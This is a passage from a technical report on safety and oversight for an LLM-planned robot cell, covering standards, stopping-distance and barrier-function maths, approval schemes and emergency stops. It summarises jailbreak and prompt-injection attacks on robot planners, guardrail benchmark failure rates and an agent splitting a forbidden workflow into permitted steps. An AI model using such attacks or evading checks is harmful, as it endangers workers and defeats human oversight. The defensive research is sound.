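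The 2025 edition of the standard replaces the 2011 edition and includes part of ISO/TS 15066. It sorts robots into two classes, which determine how reliable their safety functions must be. This reliability is rated as a performance level from a to e. At level d, a safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Performance levels cover faults rather than attacks, which the security levels of IEC 62443 address, so a safety controller with a high performance level might still accept a new configuration from anyone who knows its password.

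The new edition addresses this gap with cybersecurity requirements, which IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists as a new section, clause 5.2.16. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that the requirements in part 1 apply only as far as they concern the safety of the robot. They therefore cover an unauthorised change to the speed limit but presumably not a command that puts housings in the wrong fixture without endangering anyone, so a robot can meet ISO 10218 and still have nothing like a mission check.

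Part 1 now also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Researchers have published so many tests of prompt injection that it would be hard to argue that no one could foresee a planner following a planted note. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that part 1 excludes applications with mobile platforms, so the designers of the wheeled base will need other standards too.

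### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation turns several of these precautions into law. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a bulletin on workplace safety, and replaces a directive from 2006. Its annex of essential requirements includes these:

- Connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The planner's computer is such a device.
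- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space".
- The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.
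- If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. In the cell, the planner must not be able to start the arm while Ines is using the hand-held teaching unit.

The third requirement is close to a legal version of a mission combined with a protected zone. It may not cover a planner whose model stays fixed after installation, since such a model arguably doesn't evolve.

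The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists self-evolving machine-learning components that perform safety functions among the products that need third-party assessment. This stricter procedure gives designers a reason to use a conventional laser scanner in the safety controller and keep learned person detectors in the gateway.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera model meant to detect hands would meet this definition, but a planner meant purely for automation probably would not.

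Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the delay. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements still apply during the delay, so the gap is in AI-specific duties such as data governance. Manufacturers have also asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) sought to postpone the cybersecurity requirements because the supporting standards were not due until late 2026, but the omnibus, adopted in July, did not postpone them.

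### How much clear space a moving robot needs

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, reviews research on deciding whether a robot should carry out an action that a model proposes. Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in that business, so the review's argument that robots lack a complete layer of this kind matches a commercial interest. Its stopping-distance example is simple enough to check by hand:

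d_stop = vτ + v²/(2b) + m,

where v is the robot's speed, τ the delay before braking starts, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. For a mobile robot at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m,

d_stop = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.

The gateway has to compare the braking distance with the reliable clearance, which is the measured distance minus the possible error. If a pallet blocks part of the sensor's view and the reliable clearance falls to 0.8 m, the gateway should reject the command even if the planner is confident and Omar has signed off, because neither changes the braking distance.

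The planner can then request a lower speed. Setting d_stop to 0.8 m and solving for v gives about 1.04 m/s, so a request for 1 m/s would pass.

This formula holds only if the obstacle stands still. The robot needs 0.25 s to react and 0.75 s to brake. In that second, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a common design value, covers 1.6 m, which raises the required distance from 0.95 to 2.55 m. Speed and separation monitoring includes this extra term, so it slows robots long before anyone is close to them and can greatly reduce a plant's output.

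### Safety filters and barrier conditions

A safety filter tries to avoid a plain refusal by changing the command as little as possible. Let a be the requested action and s the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings. An engineer writes each safety constraint as a function c_k(a, s), numbered k = 1 to K, that is zero or negative when the action satisfies it. The safe actions in state s are

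A_safe(s) = { a : c_k(a, s) ≤ 0 for every k },

and the filter sends the robot the closest of them:

ã = proj(a) = the action a′ in A_safe(s) that minimises ‖a′ − a‖.

Here ‖a′ − a‖ measures how far a′ is from the request, and ã is the replacement. The filter projects the request onto the safe set, so it does not change a request that is already safe.

The closest allowed command can still be a poor substitute for the original. If the only constraint is a limit on forward speed, the projection slows a turning base without reducing its turning rate, so the base leaves its planned path. The same thing happens when a gateway clamps only one of the two values. Adding a constraint that fixes the radius of the turn makes the filter reduce both. The engineer has to include everything that matters in the constraints and prepare a stop for when no action satisfies them all. The gateway should check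 the replacement against the mission again, because Omar approved only the original motion.

A control barrier function tells the filter how fast the robot may approach a danger. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The robot may take action a only if

ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ(s, a) is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any further fall.

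Let h be the distance to a person minus 0.5 metres, and let α(h) = γh with γ = 1 per second. If the person stands still and the base approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v and the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) becomes v ≤ γh. The base may approach at 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre, and has to stop at 0.5 metres. Because h never falls faster than γh, it stays at or above h(0)e^(−γt), which is never negative. If the person walks towards the base at speed u, the limit becomes v ≤ γh − u. When the person is 2 metres away and walking at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −0.1 m/s, so the base has to back away.

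A real base can't change speed instantly, so a usable h also has to account for braking. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) presents an h that predicts the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. Standard filters assume the person keeps moving at a constant speed, which causes unnecessary halts, so this h also uses the person's acceleration. In tests that included a real UR10e arm, the better of the paper's two methods reduced the average deviation from the planned path by 63% relative to the other. That comparison measures how smoothly the arm worked and gives little evidence of how many collisions either method would prevent in a factory.

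### RoboGuard and its independent test

A rule such as "do not block an emergency exit" is harder to turn into a constraint than a distance limit, because the forbidden positions depend on where the exits are and whether anyone needs them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to work out those positions.

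An engineer gives RoboGuard general safety rules and a description of the robot's functions. While the robot runs, the second model also receives a map of the regions, objects and people the robot has found. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't easily manipulate it. It reasons through the rules and writes a constraint for each in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never enter region 4".

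Conventional software joins the n constraints into one formula,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

and converts it into a state machine. It then runs the planner's proposal through the machine one step at a time. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the robot gets the proposed plan. Otherwise, it gets one that satisfies φ_safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, but not that the language model wrote the right formula. Their system's failures came from missing constraints, especially ones that involved time or required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon.

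The simulated tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as hitting a person, with 210 trials for each kind of attack. An automated attack that rewrites prompts succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the success rate was 5.2%. In an experiment where the second model wrote its constraints without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

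On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. With only 35 attempts, the true success rate against RoboGuard could still plausibly be as high as about 8%, and the prompts were reworded requests for just seven behaviours. RoboGuard also allowed every safe task, but only ten were tested.

An independent test was less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six safety systems on the same simulated household robot, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five kinds of attack. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the planner. Two of the systems were tested in several versions, and for these the table shows the text-only version that checks instructions before planning.

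| System | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% |

RoboGuard halved the harm in the new test, whereas it nearly eliminated harm in its original tests. The new test included household dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Ravichandran and colleagues used three rules about privacy, injury and hazardous areas, which may have suited the dangers in the original tests better. The two studies also measured success differently. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between RoboGuard's two figures to its replanning, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of the first figure, which counts only cases with no intervention.

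RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot performs it, scores best in the table, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks instead of 65%. A plant would probably switch such a filter off quickly. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions but prevented the least harm. The planners were older models, though the overall ranking of the systems stayed the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o.

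Slow checks also limit what these systems can do. RoboGuard's checks took 7.6 seconds per safe task on average, and a base moving at 1.2 m/s covers about 9 metres in that time. RoboGuard can examine a plan before the robot moves, but it can't react to Omar stepping into the aisle. In the simulated comparison by Qin and colleagues, a RoboGuard-style filter detected none of the problems that arose during execution.

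### When the state estimate is wrong

The stopping-distance check, the safety filter and RoboGuard all rely on an estimate of the robot's surroundings. If the estimate is wrong, a forbidden action can look permitted. This is what Or calls a silent failure, because the robot continues to operate normally while acting on the wrong estimate.

In Or's warehouse example, an outdated map shows a clear aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut through it, a language filter passes the instruction, and the motion controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. Agreement among these three components adds no evidence that the aisle is clear.

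One defence is to check the action against every state that the evidence allows. If U is the set of those states, the gateway calculates

q(a) = the largest value of c_k(a, s) over every s in U and every k,

and accepts the action only if q(a) ≤ 0. Suppose the base needs 0.95 m to stop and the sensor reports 1.2 m of clearance. With an error of up to 0.1 m, the worst case is 1.1 m and the base may go. With an error of up to 0.4 m, the worst case is 0.8 m and it may not. A less certain sensor therefore causes more refusals.

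This protects people only if U contains the true state. An outdated map might show 2 m of clearance with an error of 0.1 m when the real clearance is 0.8 m, and the check would pass. The gateway should reject measurements that are too old, and the safety controller should measure the distance with its own laser scanner. If the scanner and map distances differ by more than their errors allow, the base should stop. Two sensors can still fail together if the same pallet blocks both.

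Adding sensor data can make a safety filter less effective. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the text of the robot's plan, the share of attacks it never interrupted rose from 44% to 66%. They suspect that ordinary household objects in the image made it more likely to miss the dangerous instruction.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

A gateway can also have a perfect picture of the surroundings, approve each action correctly and still allow an accident. Or cites benchmarks of household robots in which the danger often emerges only over several steps. Two kinds of rule address this. A sequence rule restricts the order of actions, and a cumulative budget limits their total. Four invented cases show how far each one gets:

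| Combination | Sequence rule | Cumulative budget |
|---|---|---|
| The planner opens a clamp before the gripper holds the housing | Prevents it | Doesn't help |
| The planner puts an eighth 8 kg housing on a shelf rated for 60 kg | Needs a counter | Prevents it |
| One agent releases a trolley's brake and another loads the trolley | Prevents it if the gateway tracks both agents | Doesn't help |
| A worker leaves solvent beside a heater and the planner turns the heater on | Misses it | Misses it |

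In temporal logic, the rule for the clamp is G(open → held), where G means "at every step". Machine builders have long used such rules, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires devices that enforce the order of starting and stopping wherever safety depends on that order. Finding all the dangerous sequences is difficult. Twelve skills form 144 ordered pairs, which an engineer can review in a day or two, but 1,728 sequences of three and 20,736 of four. A language model could suggest rules, but RoboGuard's missing constraints show that it would overlook some.

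Budgets require less foresight, because they work whatever order the commands come in. The gateway adds up the weight on the shelf and refuses the eighth housing, which would bring the total to 64 kg. But the total is a state estimate. If the gateway only counts approved commands, it misses the toolbox Omar puts on the shelf, so a scale under the shelf is better.

Neither rule covers the solvent case, because the worker's action never passes through the gateway. A rule about the resulting state would cover it, such as one that forbids the heater from being on while anything flammable is within a metre. A barrier condition has the same advantage because it restricts the states the robot may reach, however it gets there. Both still require a sensor that recognises solvent and an engineer who anticipated the danger.

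The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards by design where they can, and to add protective measures only for the hazards that remain. If the heater can't get hot enough to ignite the solvent, the gateway doesn't have to identify who left the solvent there.

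## Human approval, override and emergency stops

Some requests require a judgement that sensors and rules cannot make. If the planner asks to place a housing in a newly repaired fixture, the gateway can check the fixture's position and the arm's speed, but a person has to decide whether the repair is good enough. The gateway can hold the request until that person answers, provided the machine can safely wait. If a hand enters the arm's path, the machine must respond within a fraction of a second, so the safety controller makes that decision.

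### From one approver to several

Chepuri and Srivastava make the number of approvals depend on risk. Their gate gives each action a in state x a score ρ(a, x), which reflects such things as the region, the object, the force and the effect on privacy. The action then needs

- 1 approval if ρ < τ₁,
- 2 approvals if τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂,
- t approvals if ρ ≥ τ₂.

The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ come from the signed mission or from a policy that the organisation has signed. The planner can't lower the score by describing an action differently, because the normaliser converts each request to a fixed action type first. In the cell, the rule could work like this:

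| Command | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Stop the arm | Nobody |
| Run an ordinary mission | One operator |
| Use a newly repaired fixture | An operator and a setup technician |
| Change the arm's protected zone | Three of five named approvers |

Each approval should name the mission version, action, robot and expiry time. Otherwise, permission to use one repaired fixture could cover every repaired fixture. The gateway also has to recheck the cell's state after approval, since it may have changed while the request was pending.

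For two-person approval, the gateway can check for signatures from two different people with the right roles. If a larger group, such as five approvers, must all sign, one person's absence blocks the change. A threshold signature avoids this by accepting any t of n approvers.

### A three-of-five approval for the protected zone

Suppose Ines wants to move the boundary of the arm's protected zone 150 mm towards the bench to make room for a third fixture. Bram has the physical key to the safety controller's settings, but no one should be able to make this change alone. The plant names five approvers: Bram, a second safety engineer, the access administrator, the production manager and Omar. Ines is not among them because she proposed the change.

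*Crossroads* (2026) defines a threshold signature by four algorithms, which generate keys, sign, combine and verify. In the cell, they would work as follows:

1. Key generation produces one public key pk and five secret shares. Each approver keeps a share on a separate device, and the safety controller stores pk.
2. Ines's software writes the new boundary to a file. It computes a digest m of the file, the cell's identity, the version of the settings that the file replaces, an expiry time and a counter.
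3. Bram, Omar and the production manager compare the old and new boundaries on a drawing. Each signs m with their own share.
4. The combiner turns the three partial signatures into one signature σ. If a partial signature is invalid, the combiner identifies it instead.
5. Bram stops the arm, turns the physical key and loads the file. The controller recomputes m and accepts the file only if Verify(pk, m, σ) succeeds, the expiry time has not passed and the counter is new.

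As with a signed mission, the approval doesn't cover an edited file and works only once.

*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026), which has drone fleets in mind, gives two reasons to use such signatures: they still protect integrity when an attacker has some of the shares, and they still work when some signers are unavailable. Suppose each share has a 2% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

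Σ C(5, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 3 to 5 ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single approver's key. If each approver is available on 80% of days, at least three are available on 94% of days, but all five on only 33%. A higher t makes theft harder and absence more disruptive.

Real thefts are rarely independent, since one fraudulent email could reach all five approvers. The signatures also don't make the approvers' judgements independent. If three approvers all rely on Ines's drawing and it is wrong, the change still gets three valid signatures.

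A plain threshold also counts signatures regardless of role, so one of the ten possible groups of three (Omar, the access administrator and the production manager) includes no safety engineer. Bram's physical key solves this here, but for a change made over the network, the plant would have to require a safety engineer's signature separately. The combined signature usually doesn't show who signed, so the log has to record the signers' names.

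Many safety controllers can't verify a threshold signature, so a separate module could check the approvals and then unlock the change. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) warns about a similar design, in which one module checks the approvals and holds the complete signing key. Anyone who gains use of that key can bypass all the approvers.

### Supervisor override

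A supervisor override allows a temporary exception when a role's permissions block an action that is needed. For example, a housing might jam halfway into a fixture when the role's 40 N limit is too low to grip it firmly and the access administrator has gone home. IEC 62443 requires support for supervisor overrides from security level 3, but the plant has to decide most of the details.

The cell needs a shift supervisor role whose holder can override a refused command at the cell's panel, under their own login. The override should cover one command on one object, such as gripping housing 5 at 55 N, and end when the command finishes or after two minutes. It can't raise the limits in the safety controller. If it expires in mid-motion, the arm performs the stop designed for that stage of the skill.

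The planner must not hold the role that permits overrides. An override sets aside the gateway's refusal, so if the planner could invoke one, someone could trigger it with a note taped to the tray. For the same reason, the supervisor should send the override command from their own session, not the planner's. The planner can report that it is stuck, but the panel should use the gateway's records to describe the problem, because the planner's wording may come from planted text.

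The log should record the supervisor's name, the refused command, the reasons for the refusal and the override, when the override started and ended, and every command the arm carried out during it. Somebody other than the supervisor should review these entries. If supervisors override the same refusal every week, the role table is probably wrong.

Approvals need similar records, including what the approver saw, when the request appeared and when they answered. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk site store the log's latest digest elsewhere after every privileged action. The digest doesn't keep the log secret, so they also recommend encrypting sensitive fields and limiting access to the log by role.

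### When the gateway, clock or network fails

A system fails closed if it refuses requests whenever it can't make a proper decision. It fails safe if the machine then moves to, or stays in, the state least likely to cause harm. Refusing every command can leave the arm in a dangerous state, so the cell needs to fail safe as well as fail closed.

| What fails | The danger | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|
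| Gateway | The arm gets no further commands while carrying a housing | The arm's controller slows the arm and keeps the gripper closed |
| Clock | A jump forward makes valid missions look expired; a jump back revives old ones | The gateway accepts no new work, and stops use timers that count elapsed seconds |
| Network | A cancellation can't reach the arm | The controller stops the arm when the gateway's regular signal is missing |
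| Log storage | The gateway can't record its decisions | The gateway accepts no new work, but stops still go through |

AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, so it rejects them if the state estimate is stale or the registry has an error. A separate policy covers the pre-authorised stops and retreats, and lets the robot release a dangerous force. The cell should store this policy in the arm's controller, because a copy on the gateway would be unavailable if the gateway crashed.

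A robot can still hit someone while retreating, so Chepuri and Srivastava attach narrow conditions to the emergency actions. The cell might allow a retreat only if the gripper is clear of the fixture and the laser scanner detects nobody in the way.

Anyone should be able to press the emergency stop button, including a visitor with no role, so the button should connect directly to the safety circuit. If stopping the machine required a login, a worker could lose vital seconds by mistyping a password or trying to use a fingerprint reader with gloves on. Restarting the machine can require a role, because a delay there does little harm. The log will show that somebody pressed the button but not who, which is a minor drawback compared with a delayed stop.

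A person may also hesitate to press an emergency stop. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session with dancers and robots in which a woman holding the stop button worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the performance. When she did press it, she wasn't sure she had pressed it properly. This is only one case, but it suggests practising with the button in advance, which takes little effort.

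### When stopping is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an emergency stop must generally be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. The standard makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine keeps checking that it is stationary.

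Cutting the power can drop a load or trap someone. If a robot arm is pressing a worker's wrist against a fixture, its brakes may lock and hold the wrist there until someone releases the brakes. A wheeled base may stop in the path of a forklift, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops.

Handing control to a person takes time as well. *Physical AI* notes that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. If a gripper can hold a hot casting for 30 seconds and the supervisor needs two minutes to arrive, the arm has to put the casting down before the handover.

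### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK have published joint advice on AI in industrial plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Three other recommendations affect the cell:

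- The plant should push data out to the AI system, which should have no persistent access into the plant's network.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the change.
- Logs should record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine identities.

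The cell can't fully follow the advice on data, because its planner sends commands as well as receiving images. The closest option is to have the gateway start every connection. It would push images and status reports out, and collect the planner's requests from a buffer outside the control zone. The planner could not connect to the plant itself, but its requests would still come in and need checking.

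As a fallback, Omar could load the fixtures by hand or start a fixed program. The guidance also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, so he should do this regularly, not only when the planner fails.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. It contains no measurements of how well people perform in the loop.

### How well people intervene and approve

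Studies with robots suggest that people notice problems too slowly to be the main protection against a moving arm. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it making a mistake. On average, they spoke 5.09 seconds after the robot's function began if the error was in the first step, and after 15.17 seconds if it was in the second. These figures include time before the mistake was visible, so the actual reactions were faster. But even with a two-second reaction, the cell's arm would travel 300 mm at 150 mm/s before anyone spoke.

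In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot in four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new waypoint. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who waited until the robot was nearer the point where it got stuck. Waiting does little harm in an empty tunnel, but near a person it could leave too little time to stop the robot. Five experienced users are too few to say much about experts in general.

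*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* tested the situation awareness of 15 people who worked with collaborative robots in factories. Five failed the most basic level, which means they had trouble noticing key elements of their work situation.

The effect of workload is less clear. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each of four groups had more support than the one before. With the two simpler faults, the group with an AI assistant reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same support but no assistant. With the third, which set off a flood of alarms, the assistant made no significant difference to reaction times or errors. Prioritising the alarms did reduce errors there, so a busy operator may benefit more from fewer messages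 than from an extra recommendation.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), however, reports that remote operators of automated vehicles could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But these operators were alert and rested, so the result may not hold late in a shift.

The most detailed evidence on human approval comes from software agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Many of these violating requests looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that it had earlier built from private data. Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt.

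| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

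Better prompts helped, but even with the best one, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. Reviewers in a plant would see far fewer unsafe requests. In a separate test with one agent, an automatic monitor that blocked violations cut unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. That result isn't directly comparable with the reviewers' decisions, but it supports using automatic checks wherever a rule can express the restriction.

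The cell could use the same idea in its prompts. Omar would have a reason to refuse if the prompt read "This brings the load to 64 kg on a shelf rated for 60 kg" instead of "Place housing 8 on the shelf", which looks routine.

Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about software agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

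Using a physical control can become automatic too. Train drivers use a dead man's handle to show that they are alert. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers in a simulator rarely missed a response, and the miss rate didn't change meaningfully between an earlier and a later drive. The paper suggests that a highly practised response is a poor indicator of fatigue. Similarly, an enabling switch shows that Omar's hand is on it, but not that he is watching the arm.

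### Keeping approval for rare changes

One reply to this evidence is that people can review well if the system asks them rarely enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer will tend to approve without reading. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but five hundred is realistic for the cell. Twenty batches of 12 housings, with one pick and one place for each housing, produce 480 requests a day. At 33 seconds per review, those requests would take about 4.4 hours, while approving one mission per batch would take 11 minutes.

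*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that more human involvement everywhere would increase complacency, and that people should be involved where they can judge competently. NSA (2025), summarising the December guidance, also recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions".

The plant still has to decide which changes are consequential, and people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The plant should therefore use features that software can check, such as whether a command widens a limit, adds a permission or can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends considering reversibility. Drilling a hole in a housing, for example, is harder to undo than placing the housing in a fixture.

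When approval is rarely required, approvers get little practice. An approver who sees one zone change a year may not remember what to look for, and nobody reviews the routine commands that a faulty rule lets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having people regularly do the task without AI and rotating them between tasks. It also describes shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a warning sign, which a plant can look for in its logs.

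A more direct test is to send reviewers faulty requests on purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this for financial agents and blocking each test action before it takes effect. In the cell, the gateway could occasionally send Omar a mission with the wrong fixture for approval, then discard it whatever he answers. If he often approves them, the plant should not count his signature as protection against a wrong fixture until it improves the prompt or reduces the number of requests.
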